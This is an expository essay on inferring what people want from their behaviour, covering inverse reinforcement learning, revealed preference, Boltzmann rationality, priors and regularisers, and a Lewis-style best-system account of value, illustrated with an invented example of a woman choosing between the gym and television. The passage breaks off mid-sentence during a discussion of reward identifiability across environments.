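# Simplicity, strength and prior choice in inferring human preferences from behaviour

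## Inferring what a person wants from what the person does

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from a record of what the person does. In the examples in Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026), a labour economist infers workers' preferences from the job offers they accept, a robotics engineer infers expert drivers' preferences from how they drive in traffic, and a health economist infers how physicians weigh risk against benefit from their treatment decisions. The record in such cases contains situations and choices, but not how much the person valued each choice, which the observer has to infer.

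Many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. Someone who stays at home every evening may love being at home, or may want to go out but be too nervous. A longer record of evenings at home does not settle which. Choosing between the explanations requires something besides the record, such as a bias towards simple explanations, a prior opinion, or an assumption that people mostly act sensibly.

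### Where the problem arose

Economists were the first to face this problem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). But his proposal led to a technique called revealed preference, which is still used to construct a preference ordering from observed choices and to test whether those choices are consistent. Behaviourists and mentalists still disagree about what such an ordering describes. Behaviourists take a preference to be only a pattern in choices, while mentalists take it to be a state of mind and point out that a choice such as where to study depends on what the person believes as well as what the person values.

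A second line of work, structural estimation, fits numerical models of preferences to data on choices. Daniel McFadden did this in 1973 for single choices, and John Rust extended the method in 1987 to sequences in which each choice affects later options. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace how this work and later work in machine learning converged on nearly the same mathematics.

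The machine-learning version is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical statement of what is worth achieving, and trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell stated the problem in 1998, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the abstract, they identified a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal.

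### Ana's twenty evenings

A small invented example illustrates the problem. An observer records what Ana does on 20 evenings. She goes to the gym on the 5 evenings for which a friend had booked her a class, and watches television on the other 15. The observer compares four models of Ana.

| Model | What Ana wants | How the evenings come about | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Television | She chooses with noise and ignores bookings | Television with 75% probability every evening |
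| B | The gym | She gives in to television unless she has a booking | Gym with 95% probability if she has a booking, television with 95% if not |
| C | Nothing stated | A bare list of what she did | None beyond the list |
| D | Television, but she dislikes wasting a booking | She acts on both wants with few slips | The same as Model B |

Models B and D make identical predictions, each with 95% confidence, and both are right on all 20 evenings, but they attribute different preferences to Ana.

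The simplest rule of revealed preference does not help much here. It counts one option as at least as good as another if the person chooses it from some set that contains both. Ana has chosen television over the gym and the gym over television, so by this rule she is indifferent between them. If an observer describes the options more finely, the rule gives Model D's ordering, because Ana went to the gym when staying in would have wasted a booking and stayed in when it would have wasted nothing. The rule cannot produce Model B under either description, because it treats every choice as an expression of preference, never as giving in.

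### Policy, reward and planner

We can state B and D's disagreement more clearly by separating three things, using the terms from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A *policy* specifies what a person does in each situation. Ana's evenings involve two situations, having a booking and not having one, and two actions, watching television and going to the gym. Her behaviour matches the policy "gym with a booking, television without". A policy can also give a probability for each action instead of a single action, as in Models A, B and D.

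A *reward function* gives a value to each action in each situation and so states what the person wants. The *planner* is the function that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's skill, and also every bias, lapse and mistake. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π (the Greek letter pi) the policy, then

p(R) = π.

Any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is compatible with the policy. In Model D, the reward is higher for television than for the gym and includes a loss for a wasted booking, and the planner is nearly faultless. In Model B, the reward is higher for the gym, and the planner has a weakness that a booking overcomes. These two pairs have different planners and different rewards but yield the same policy. Model C contains neither a planner nor a reward, so it is not a planner-reward pair.

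An observer can learn a person's policy by watching, but cannot see the reward or the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further watching would add nothing. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Such a planner describes nobody well, but nothing in the behaviour rules it out.

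Even a well-chosen new situation would not by itself separate Model B from Model D. Suppose the gym lets Ana cancel a class without charge. Under Model D, we would expect her to cancel and stay in, because cancelling wastes nothing. But if she does cancel, a defender of Model B can still answer that the same weakness that keeps her on the sofa also led her to cancel. This amended Model B may look strained, and an observer may well have good reason to drop it, but that reason will come from a view about which planners are believable rather than from the cancelled class.

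### Why infer a reward at all

An observer who only wants to predict what Ana will do next evening can use her policy alone, without inferring what she wants. Models B and D predict this equally well. Learning a policy directly from examples is a standard technique called imitation learning, and it doesn't assume that the person acts well.

A friend who wants to help Ana should book more classes if Model B is right, but should stop if Model D is right, since each booking keeps her from what she would rather do. An assistant that copied her policy would reproduce the television evenings without being able to tell whether she wanted them or had given in to them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the need to outperform the person as one reason to prefer a reward to an imitated policy.

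Another reason to infer what people want is that circumstances change. A policy covers only the situations the observer has seen, whereas a reward function together with a planner yields behaviour in situations that have never occurred. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners want and computed what they would do under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The finding that most citizens would be better off depends on the estimated preferences, so no summary of past behaviour could have supplied it.

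IRL also works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Engineers also value reward functions for their compactness. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. That holds for the right reward function, but Rawat and Rust show that rewards that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can imply different behaviour in another. A wrong choice among them may therefore do no visible harm until the environment changes.

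### Boltzmann rationality

Most work in the field deals with the hidden planner by assuming one. The usual assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*: the chance that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(β × its value). Written out for action a in situation s,

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking the action, including whatever reward is likely to follow later. For a single evening with no after-effects it is simply the reward. The number β, which is zero or positive, measures how consistently the person goes for the better option. At zero the person picks at random, and as β grows the best action crowds out the rest.

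Model A has this form. The odds of television against the gym are 3 to 1, so β times the difference in value must equal the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The evenings determine only this product, not β or the difference in value separately. A strong preference pursued carelessly can produce the same 75% as a mild preference pursued carefully. Pitis (2026) concludes more generally, in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, that choice data identify only β multiplied by the scale of the rewards.

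Model D also has this form. Odds of 19 to 1 for television on an evening without a booking require a product of about 2.94. The same odds for the gym on an evening with a booking require the dislike of waste to count for twice as much, about 5.89, because it must cancel television's advantage and give the gym an equal one.

Researchers interpret the noise in different ways. In the tradition of McFadden and Rust, the chooser makes no mistakes, but each option carries an extra payoff that the chooser knows and the observer does not. If these hidden payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the formula above holds exactly. Much of the IRL literature instead adds a bonus for varied behaviour, and Kang proves that the two accounts give the same probabilities for everything an observer can record when their scales are suitably matched. Others treat the noise as error. Under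 Model A, then, Ana's five gym evenings may be mistakes, or something the observer could not see may have made the gym the better choice each time.

Boltzmann rationality is popular because it is simple to compute with and allows for imperfect choices. It is the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's choices between two answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that developers usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Boltzmann rationality has a known defect when options are near-duplicates. If the observer lists two television channels as separate actions, each as attractive to Ana as television was before, the formula raises her predicted chance of staying in from 75% to 86%, though nothing about Ana has changed. Pitis identifies this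 sensitivity to similar options as the rule's main failure.

A limitation that matters more for inferring what Ana wants is that, with β above zero, the action a person takes most often in a situation must be the one the person values most there. Ana watched television on all 15 evenings without a booking, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that she preferred television on those evenings, without considering Model B. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same criticism more generally. People depart from rationality in systematic ways, and an observer who assumes this planner will interpret a mistake that somebody repeats every time as a preference.

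### Bayes' rule and penalties

A learner, meaning the person or program that draws the inference, can keep several models in play by giving each a probability. Bayes' rule states how the probabilities should change once the behaviour is in:

P(model | behaviour) = P(behaviour | model) × P(model) / P(behaviour).

P(model) is the *prior*, the probability of the model before the learner sees any data. P(behaviour | model) is the *fit*, or likelihood, which is the probability of what the person did, given the model. The left-hand side is the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the rule to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), using a prior over reward functions and a Boltzmann formula for the likelihood. They also assumed that the person's policy stays fixed, so the learner can multiply the probabilities of the separate actions together.

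The hypothesis in this rule has to be a whole preference model. A reward function alone assigns no probability to any behaviour. To find the fit of a reward, the learner must average over planners,

P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(behaviour | R, p) × P(p),

and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this sum is undefined until somebody supplies P(p), a prior over planners. Ramachandran and Amir in effect put all of that prior on one planner.

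Many algorithms mention no prior. They look for the model that minimises a sum of two terms, a measure of misfit and a penalty, or *regulariser*, that makes some models more costly than others. The two procedures are closely related. Take misfit to be −log P(behaviour | model). The learner then minimises

−log P(behaviour | model) + penalty(model).

The negative logarithm of the right-hand side of Bayes' rule is −log P(behaviour | model) − log P(model), plus a term that is the same for every model and can be ignored. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the model with the smallest sum has the largest posterior. So if the penalty equals −log P(model), penalised fitting selects the model that Bayesian inference finds most probable. Conversely, exp(−penalty), rescaled so that the total over all models is 1, is a prior, provided that the total is finite. An engineer who adds a penalty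 for convenience has therefore adopted a prior, perhaps without meaning to. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this correspondence to recast several earlier IRL algorithms as searches for the most probable reward. The correspondence holds only for the single most probable model, so a learner that averages over the whole posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, can arrive at a different reward from the same prior and data.

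Models B and D assign the same probability to each of Ana's evenings, so the likelihoods cancel in the rule and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A learner who began by thinking Model D four times as probable as Model B still thinks so after the twentieth evening, and would after another 2,000 of the same kind. A learner who works with penalties reaches the same preference for Model D by giving Model B an extra penalty of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4.

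## Simplicity, strength and fit as standards for a preference model

After twenty evenings, the learner still weighs Models B and D exactly as it did in its prior. A prior can come from an opinion about people or from general standards for a good summary, which favour models that are short and predict a lot. The American philosopher David Lewis used such standards to define the laws of nature.

### Lewis's account of laws

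Lewis proposed in 1973 that the laws of nature are whatever the best summary of the world's history contains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey held earlier versions of the idea. On this view, the world consists of particular facts about what is where and when. The laws describe those facts economically, and nothing forces particles to follow them.

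On Lewis's account, the laws of nature belong to the *system* with the best balance of simplicity and strength. *Accept No Substitutes* (Sider, 2025) describes a system as a set of true sentences that includes everything its members logically imply. A system is simple if a short list of basic sentences, its axioms, generates the rest, and strong if it rules out much of what might have happened.

It is easy to make a system simple or strong if it doesn't have to be both. In *Laws of Physics*, Chen (2023) imagines a world of charged particles and electromagnetic fields and compares three systems for describing it. The first lists the field strengths and charges at every point of space and time, which leaves nothing out but is enormously long. The second contains only the sentence "Things exist", which is very short but almost uninformative. The third consists of Maxwell's equations and the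 law for the force on a charge. It contains less information than the list and takes longer to state than "Things exist", but it balances simplicity and strength far better than either, so its equations are the laws of that world.

The account also explains why some true generalisations are not laws. Chen's example is that every coin in a certain pocket is silver. Adding that sentence to physics would make the system longer but rule out hardly anything, so the best system leaves it out.

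Lewis allowed systems to contain statements about chance, even though chances are not among the particular facts. For example, a radioactive atom either decays within the hour or does not, and its 50% chance of decaying is not a further event. To judge systems that contain such statements, he added a standard called fit. One system fits better than another if it gives a higher probability to the history that actually occurred.

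Two systems may also tie for the best balance. *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System* (Demarest and Wilhelm, 2026) adopts the standard formulation, in which a sentence states a law only if it belongs to every system that achieves the best balance, so when systems tie, only the sentences they share count as laws.

### From laws to a person's values

The same competition can be held for a person, with what the person does in each situation as the particular facts. The competitors are preference models, including planner-reward pairs and models such as C that contain no reward. Each model is scored on simplicity, strength and fit together, and the one with the best score is the best system of the facts about that person. The *best-system account of value* is the view that a person's values are the ones this best system assigns to them. On this view, if Model D won, it would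 be true that Ana prefers television and dislikes wasting a booking.

The best-system account defines what Ana wants, whereas a method of inference only estimates it. A learner can use simplicity as evidence about wants that exist independently of any summary, as a doctor uses temperature as evidence of infection, and such evidence can mislead. On the best-system account, a learner can still pick the wrong model by miscalculating or having too few facts, but the best model cannot be wrong about what Ana wants, because that model defines her wants.

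Lewis's requirement that systems contain only true sentences cannot apply to statements about wants, because under this definition "Ana prefers the gym" is neither true nor false until the best system has been chosen. Rewards are more like chances in his account than like ordinary laws. Neither a chance nor a reward is one of the particular facts, but a system may include either if doing so makes it a better summary of those facts.

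The best-system account of value extends Lewis's account of laws, and nobody seems to have defended it in print in exactly this form. Lewis came close to it himself. The philosopher Schwarz points out in *The Relativity of Best Systems* that Lewis held a kind of best-system theory of beliefs and desires as well as of laws, on which people have the beliefs and desires that make best sense of their behaviour according to ordinary psychology. But ordinary psychology includes expectations about how a reasonable person thinks and acts, whereas simplicity and strength apply equally to people and planets. Schwarz also notes that Lewis worried much more about whether the standards for laws come from us than about whether the standards for beliefs and desires do.

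Lewis also doubted that the relevant facts should concern one person alone. *Radical Interpretation PS*, his postscript to an essay about interpreting a man called Karl, allows that Karl might desire fame even though the best interpretation of Karl in isolation assigns him no such desire. Karl has the desire if he is in an inner state that the best interpretation of human beings in general identifies as a desire for fame. In Ana's case, the relevant facts would then include facts about other people and about her inner states. If the best interpretation of people in general classes the state that keeps her on the sofa as giving in, Model B gains support that her twenty evenings could not provide. But the learner would still need to interpret people in general, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any reward is compatible with any policy applies to them too.

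### What each standard measures

A model is *simpler* if it is shorter. Demarest and Wilhelm count a system as simpler if it has fewer basic axioms, but anyone can reduce that count to one, without shortening the system, by joining all the axioms with "and". A convenient unit of length is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. A model's length depends on the language it is written in, which is why Lewis restricted the vocabulary of his systems.

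*Fit* is the probability that a model gives to the behaviour that occurred. We can measure it in bits too, as −log₂ P(behaviour | model), where fewer bits mean a better fit. An evening's behaviour scores 0.07 bits if the model gave it a probability of 95%, 1 bit at 50%, and 4.32 bits at 5%.

*Strength* is how much possible behaviour a model rules out, whether or not the model is right. Demarest and Wilhelm call one system stronger than another if it rules out everything the other does and more. Many pairs of systems can't be compared this way, because each rules out something the other allows. Lewis had a more general measure in mind, which Sider describes as the size of the set of possible worlds in which the system is true, with a smaller set meaning a stronger system.

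Models with probabilities need a graded measure of strength. Model B gives a 5% chance to a gym evening without a booking, so strictly it rules out no evening, but it is clearly stronger than a model that treats every evening as a coin toss. One way to measure strength is to calculate the average number of bits needed to encode each evening's outcome if the model's own probabilities were correct, and subtract that from the 1 bit needed for a coin toss. By this measure Model A has a strength of 0.19 bits per evening and Models B and D have 0.71.

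Suppose an observer reverses Model B's predictions, so that the new model gives a 95% chance of television with a booking and a 95% chance of the gym without one. Its strength is still 0.71 bits per evening, because its predictions are just as definite. But its fit is very poor, because it gives only a 5% chance to the actual choice on each of the twenty evenings. Its total log loss is 86.4 bits, compared with 1.48 for Model B.

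A model can also fit well without being strong, if it allows any behaviour. One such hypothesis is that Ana has some reward function and some planner, with no restriction on either. Whatever she does, a learner can find a pair that gives her behaviour a probability of 1, so the hypothesis fits perfectly after the event but rules out nothing. A single pair may still be very strong, since it may predict exactly one course of behaviour. A learner who reports how well the best pair fits, but not how many pairs were available, leaves out the weakness of the hypothesis.

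*Balance* is how much of one standard to give up for another, such as how many bits of extra length are worth one bit of better fit. Roberts, Lange and Woodward have each argued that strength should not be given up for simplicity at all, because scientists do not do so. *Sacrificing strength in the best systems account* (2025) replies that scientists can systematise only their experience, while the best system must systematise the entire world. The same distinction applies to people. A learner watching Ana has seen a few evenings and wants to predict the rest, whereas a definition of her values has to summarise all the facts about her. Refusing to give up any strength in that definition would oddly favour a complete list of what she did, since that is the strongest summary of her life.

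### Observed behaviour and new circumstances

A model can be strong about one range of behaviour and empty about another. Model C specifies exactly what Ana did on all twenty evenings but makes no prediction about the twenty-first. Models B and D also cover future evenings with the same two kinds of circumstances. Whether they cover other circumstances depends on how detailed their planners are. For example, Model D makes a definite prediction about what Ana will do if cancellation is free, but Model B makes none until someone specifies whether a booking she can cancel still overcomes her weakness.

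Economists often build preference models to make strong predictions about new circumstances. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) cites Bernheim and Rangel's description of the usual procedure. Economists observe choices from some sets of options, define a family of utility functions (numerical rankings of the options), estimate which member of the family applies, and use it to infer choices from sets where none have been observed. The observed choices test only the model's fit to them, and its predictions for the new sets depend largely on which family was chosen.

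A defender of the best-system account of value has to decide whether the facts to summarise include what a person would do in new circumstances. If only Ana's actual behaviour counts, a model gets no credit for what it implies she would do if the gym offered free cancellation, which it never does. If her dispositions count as well, there is a fact about what she would do, and a model that gets it right fits better. But the dispositions must not include facts such as what Ana would do if she wanted to be fit, because the account is supposed to explain what wanting to be fit consists in. What she would do if the class were free to cancel is acceptable, because we can describe that situation without mentioning her wants.

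### How economists measure strength

Economists met the problem of weak theories when they tested whether consumers behave consistently. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, observe that when the data pass such a test, it is hard to know whether to regard this as a triumph for economic theory or as a warning that almost any data would pass. To tell these apart, they used a measure from Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*:

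predictive success = hit rate − area.

The *hit rate* is the share of observations that agree with the theory. The *area* is the share of possible behaviour that the theory allows. In tests of consumer behaviour, economists usually estimate the area by generating random purchase data sets and finding the share that pass. If 95% of real shoppers pass a test but 90% of random data sets do too, predictive success, which is the hit rate minus the area, is only 0.05. A theory that 60% of shoppers and 10% of random data sets satisfy scores 0.50, although it is wrong about many more people. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to data that followed the same consumers over time, and found that it can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform.

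For Ana there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible records of twenty evenings. The hypothesis that she has some reward and some planner allows them all, so its hit rate and its area are both 1 and its predictive success is 0. The theory that she goes to the gym exactly when she has a booking allows only the record that occurred, and scores almost 1. Model C's list also allows only that record, so it gets the same score. Selten's measure combines fit with strength but does not measure simplicity. It works well for theories that an economist states before seeing the data, but it cannot detect when somebody has written a theory to fit data they have already seen.

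Most models of choice have adjustable parameters and match behaviour more or less closely, so counting the behaviours they allow is too crude. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form*, instead measure how well a model can fit hypothetical data sets, drawn at random subject only to minimal conditions such as that people prefer more money to less. A model that can fit almost all of them well is not restrictive, so its success with real data is weak evidence for it. The paper applies this method to two widely used models from behavioural economics. Cumulative Prospect Theory describes how people choose between gambles when they weigh probabilities unevenly and treat losses differently from gains. The Poisson Cognitive Hierarchy Model describes players of a game who differ in how many steps ahead they reason about one another.

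*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) develops this measure further. It expresses restrictiveness as a theory's expected discrepancy from a reference rule, divided by the largest expected discrepancy any theory could have. A theory that can match everything has a restrictiveness of 0.

In Ana's case, a policy consists of two probabilities of watching television, one for evenings with a booking and one for evenings without. In a random policy, each probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The discrepancy between two policies is the squared difference in probability, averaged over the two situations. A theory that predicts television with certainty every evening has an expected discrepancy of 1/3 from a random policy, which is the largest possible.

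The theory that bookings make no difference is Model A with its 75% left open. Its best match to a random policy is the average of the policy's two probabilities, which gives an expected discrepancy of 1/24 and so a restrictiveness of 1/8. The theory that a booking never makes television more likely has a restrictiveness of 1/16. Models B and D both become this theory if we leave their percentages open, so restrictiveness doesn't distinguish them either. The hypothesis that allows any reward with any planner has a restrictiveness of 0.

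*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* also defines a broader measure that accounts for how probable each parameter value is. When all the probability is on one value, the theory makes a single prediction and is maximally restrictive, whatever its form. A narrow prior can therefore make a flexible model strong. When a learner infers rewards, some of its model's strength may come from the prior rather than the model's structure.

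Both measures make Lewis's idea of size more definite, but each requires a decision about what counts as possible behaviour. If Ana's evenings are drawn by coin toss, a week of strict alternation is as likely as a week of television every evening. An economist who thought people rarely alternate would draw different random records and find a different area for the same theory.

### Preferences as a unifying theory of choices

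In economics, the view most similar to the best-system account is behaviourism about preferences. Beck, who opposes it, states it as the claim that preferences are nothing more than concise descriptions of patterns in choices. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke defends the similar claim that economists who assign a preference are giving a shorthand description of choices.

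In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) defends the claim that revealed preferences can explain choices against two objections. The first is that a description of choices cannot explain them. If preferring tea to coffee is just choosing tea over coffee, then "she chose tea because she prefers it" amounts to "she chose tea because she chose tea". The second is that a scientific theory should give causes where it can, and revealed preferences give none. Vredenburgh replies that both objections rely on a view of explanation that the revealed preference theorist should reject in favour of a unificationist view, on which a theory explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns. The preference for tea then explains this morning's choice by showing that it fits a pattern shared by many other choices.

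In both Vredenburgh's defence and Lewis's account, a good theory covers many facts with few assumptions. The two differ in subject, because Vredenburgh defends a way of explaining choices in social science. A preference that unifies someone's choices need not match what is good for them or what they would endorse.

*Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2023) adds a causal defence. It defines a dispositional preference as a simple behavioural rule that leads to the same choice across a particular type of context. The main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which members of two groups live on a grid and move if the share of neighbours from their own group falls below a threshold. When the groups are about equal in size and have the same threshold, a segregated pattern emerges once the threshold exceeds one third. The result depends on when residents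 would move, not why, so a purely behavioural preference is enough to explain it.

One of Beck's objections is the mentalists' point about beliefs. A man who swallows a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream has not shown a preference for wasabi. Another objection is about causes. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and would also choose a lottery ticket for coffee over one for tea. If someone interferes only with her first choice, so that her hand closes on the tea, we have no reason to expect her to choose the ticket for tea. The interference doesn't change whatever produced both choices, and Beck thinks economists are referring to that underlying cause when they use preferences in causal explanations.

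Ana's dispositional preference is for the gym when she has a booking and for television when she does not. This is easy to state, unifies all twenty evenings and requires no guess about her psychology. But it is exactly what Models B and D have in common, so her friend cannot use it to decide whether to book more classes. Beck's objections give a reason to look for something that explains the pattern, but an observer would need evidence besides her choices to find it.

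### Scoring the four models of Ana

*Best Systems in Lawless Worlds (2025)* illustrates Lewis's account with a book that God writes about the world, with general axioms in Part A and particular facts in Part B. A theory is simpler when Part A has fewer and simpler axioms, and stronger when those axioms make more of the facts in Part B redundant. According to the paper, many critics have complained that Lewis's account does not specify how to measure the simplicity of a single regularity.

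Information theory lets us measure both parts of such a book in bits. Suppose we send Ana's record to someone who knows which evenings had bookings but not what she did. The first part of the message describes a model, and the second gives whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the record. Outcomes that the model makes probable get short codes, so the ideal length of the second part is −log₂ P(behaviour | model), the same quantity that measures fit. This is a *two-part code*, and the principle of *minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model with the shortest total message.

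Let L be the length of a model's description and w the weight on that length. A model's total cost is then

w × L + (−log₂ P(behaviour | model)),

and the model with the lowest cost wins. The principle of minimum description length sets w to 1. Here w can vary, so that it plays the part of Lewis's balance.

The number of bits needed to encode the evenings depends on each model's predictions. Under Model A, each of the 15 television evenings takes 0.415 bits and each of the 5 gym evenings takes 2 bits, for a total of 16.23. Models B and D gave 95% probability to what happened on every evening, so each evening takes 0.074 bits, for a total of 1.48. Model C's description already lists every evening at one bit each, so it takes 20 bits and leaves nothing to encode. For this example, we assume description lengths of 5 bits for Model A, which needs only one percentage, and 15 bits each for Models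 B and D, which also have to describe the effect of a booking.

| Model | Description (bits) | Encoding the evenings (bits) | Cost at w = 0.2 | Cost at w = 1 | Cost at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 16.23 | 17.23 | 21.23 | 26.23 |
| B | 15 | 1.48 | 4.48 | 16.48 | 31.48 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 |
| D | 15 | 1.48 | 4.48 | 16.48 | 31.48 |

Model C ranks first when w, the weight on description length, is below about 0.30. It needs 5 more bits of description than Models B and D but saves 1.48 bits of encoding, and the threshold is the ratio 1.48/5. Above that weight, Models B and D tie for first until w reaches about 1.475. Beyond that point Model A ranks first, because the 10 bits of description it saves relative to Models B and D outweigh its 14.75 extra bits of encoding.

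The weight on simplicity therefore changes what we conclude Ana wants, even though nothing about Ana changes. With a high weight, we conclude that she wants television and treat her evenings at the gym as noise. With a medium weight, we treat those evenings as evidence that she either wants the gym or dislikes waste. With a low weight, the best summary of her behaviour doesn't include any wants.

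In Bayesian terms, a weight of w corresponds to a prior proportional to 2^(−wL). Model A begins about a thousand times as probable as Model B at w = 1, and about a million times as probable at w = 2. The twenty evenings favour Model B by a factor of about 27,500, which overturns the prior at w = 1 but not at w = 2.

There is a good reason to set w to 1, since a bit adds the same length to either part of the message. But the choice of model still depends on how the description lengths are set. If stating the effect of a booking took 10 more bits, Models B and D would each total 26.48 bits at w = 1, and Model C would be chosen with 20.

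The choice of weight matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose Ana's next twenty evenings follow the same pattern. Model C's list grows to 40 bits and the other models need twice as many bits to encode her behaviour, so Models B and D now tie for first at any weight between about 0.12 and 2.95. After 200 such evenings, the range is about 0.08 to 14.7. With a long record, an observer can reject both the bare list and the model that ignores bookings without settling on a precise weight.

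More evidence of this kind cannot break the tie between Models B and D. They have the same length and the same fit, so they score equally at every weight and after any number of similar evenings. If a different language made Model D one bit shorter, Model D would beat Model B at every weight above zero, because of the choice of language rather than the choice of weight.

Under Lewis's rule for ties, the best-system account of value would count as true of Ana only what the winning models share. They all predict that she will probably go to the gym if she has a booking and probably watch television if she doesn't, but they don't agree on whether she would rather be at the gym on an evening without a booking. For a learner, the data would leave that question open, whereas on the best-system account, given these facts and standards, it would have no answer.

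## How regularisers choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour

Models B and D tie because each pairs a different reward with a different planner. If the observer knows Ana's planner, Model B's explanation that she gives in to television is no longer available. Even then, her behaviour does not settle what she wants, because she may choose an act for its own sake or for what it leads to.

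We can show this by leaving her bookings aside and adding her mornings. On an evening without a booking, Ana watches television with 95% probability. Suppose she wakes rested after television and tired after the gym, because the classes end late. She makes no choice in the morning. She just gets up, and another evening follows. We set the discount factor, γ (gamma), to 0.9, so a reward counts for 10% less with each step it is delayed. We also set β, the consistency of her choices, to 1. Odds of 19 to 1 then mean that television is worth 2.94 more to her than the gym, including the later rewards that follow from each.

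Two rewards produce exactly this behaviour. The *television reward* gives Ana 2.94 for watching television and zero for everything else. The *sleep reward* gives her 3.27 for a rested morning and zero for everything else. The rested morning comes one step after the choice, so it adds 0.9 × 3.27 = 2.94 to the value of television.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

If Ana always took the best available action, a reward of zero everywhere would fit whatever she did, since all actions would be equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention this case and another that is nearly as uninformative, a reward that is positive for whatever the person does and zero for everything else. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best actions unchanged, because it preserves the order of the options.

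A less obvious change is called *shaping*. Let r(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. Pick any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each situation, called a potential, and define

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reward for each step now includes the discounted potential of the situation the person enters, minus the potential of the one they leave. Over a long run, these terms cancel. The potential added when Ana enters the morning is subtracted when she leaves it, and the two amounts are equal after discounting. Only the subtracted potential of the starting situation remains, and it is the same whatever she does. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every course of action by the same amount.

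The television reward becomes the sleep reward if we set Φ to −3.27 for a rested morning and to zero elsewhere. Watching television then gives a reward of 2.94 − 0.9 × 3.27 ≈ 0, and leaving the rested morning gives a reward of 3.27.

### What behaviour does fix

The *entropy-regularised* planner is the version of Boltzmann rationality that adds a bonus for varied behaviour. Under this planner, the probabilities of Ana's choices provide information about her reward that a record of her best actions would not. A reward of zero would make her choose at random, so her 95% choice probability rules it out. If the observer knows β, Ana's behaviour also determines the scale of her reward.

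Shaping is all that remains. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v over situations, exactly one reward produces π while making v(s) the total that the person can expect from situation s onwards:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′, and the sum runs over all situations s′. The behaviour determines the first term. The other two are shaping, with −v as the potential. The observer can choose v freely, and more data from the same environment cannot narrow the choice. Kang states that two rewards yield the same policy if and only if they differ by a potential, and credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of sequential choice.

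We can check the theorem by counting. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward has n × k entries. The probabilities in each situation must sum to 1, so a policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n entries of the reward free. Ana's reward has four entries: television, the gym, a rested morning and a tired morning. Her behaviour gives one number, the odds of television against the gym, so three entries are free.

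Cao and colleagues say the difficulty arises because an action's value combines its immediate reward with preferences over what comes next. An observer can learn from behaviour how these values compare, but not how much of each comes from the immediate reward.

### Watching the same person in a second environment

Suppose the gym moves its classes to the early evening, and Ana's favourite programme moves to midnight. Now she wakes rested after the gym and tired after television. She would still choose television 95% of the time under the television reward, but would choose the gym 95% of the time under the sleep reward.

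Let x be how much more Ana values television than the gym for its own sake, and m how much more she values a rested morning than a tired one. The log odds of her choosing television are x + 0.9m under the old timetable and x − 0.9m under the new one, so her choices under the two timetables together determine x and m. If she watches television on half of the evenings under the new timetable, x − 0.9m is zero, which gives x = 1.47 and m = 1.64. She then cares about both the evening activity itself and how rested she is the next morning.

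Cao and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Suppose an observer knows the policies of two people with the same reward, who face different transition probabilities or discount the future at different rates. The reward is then fixed up to an added constant if the two environments are *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

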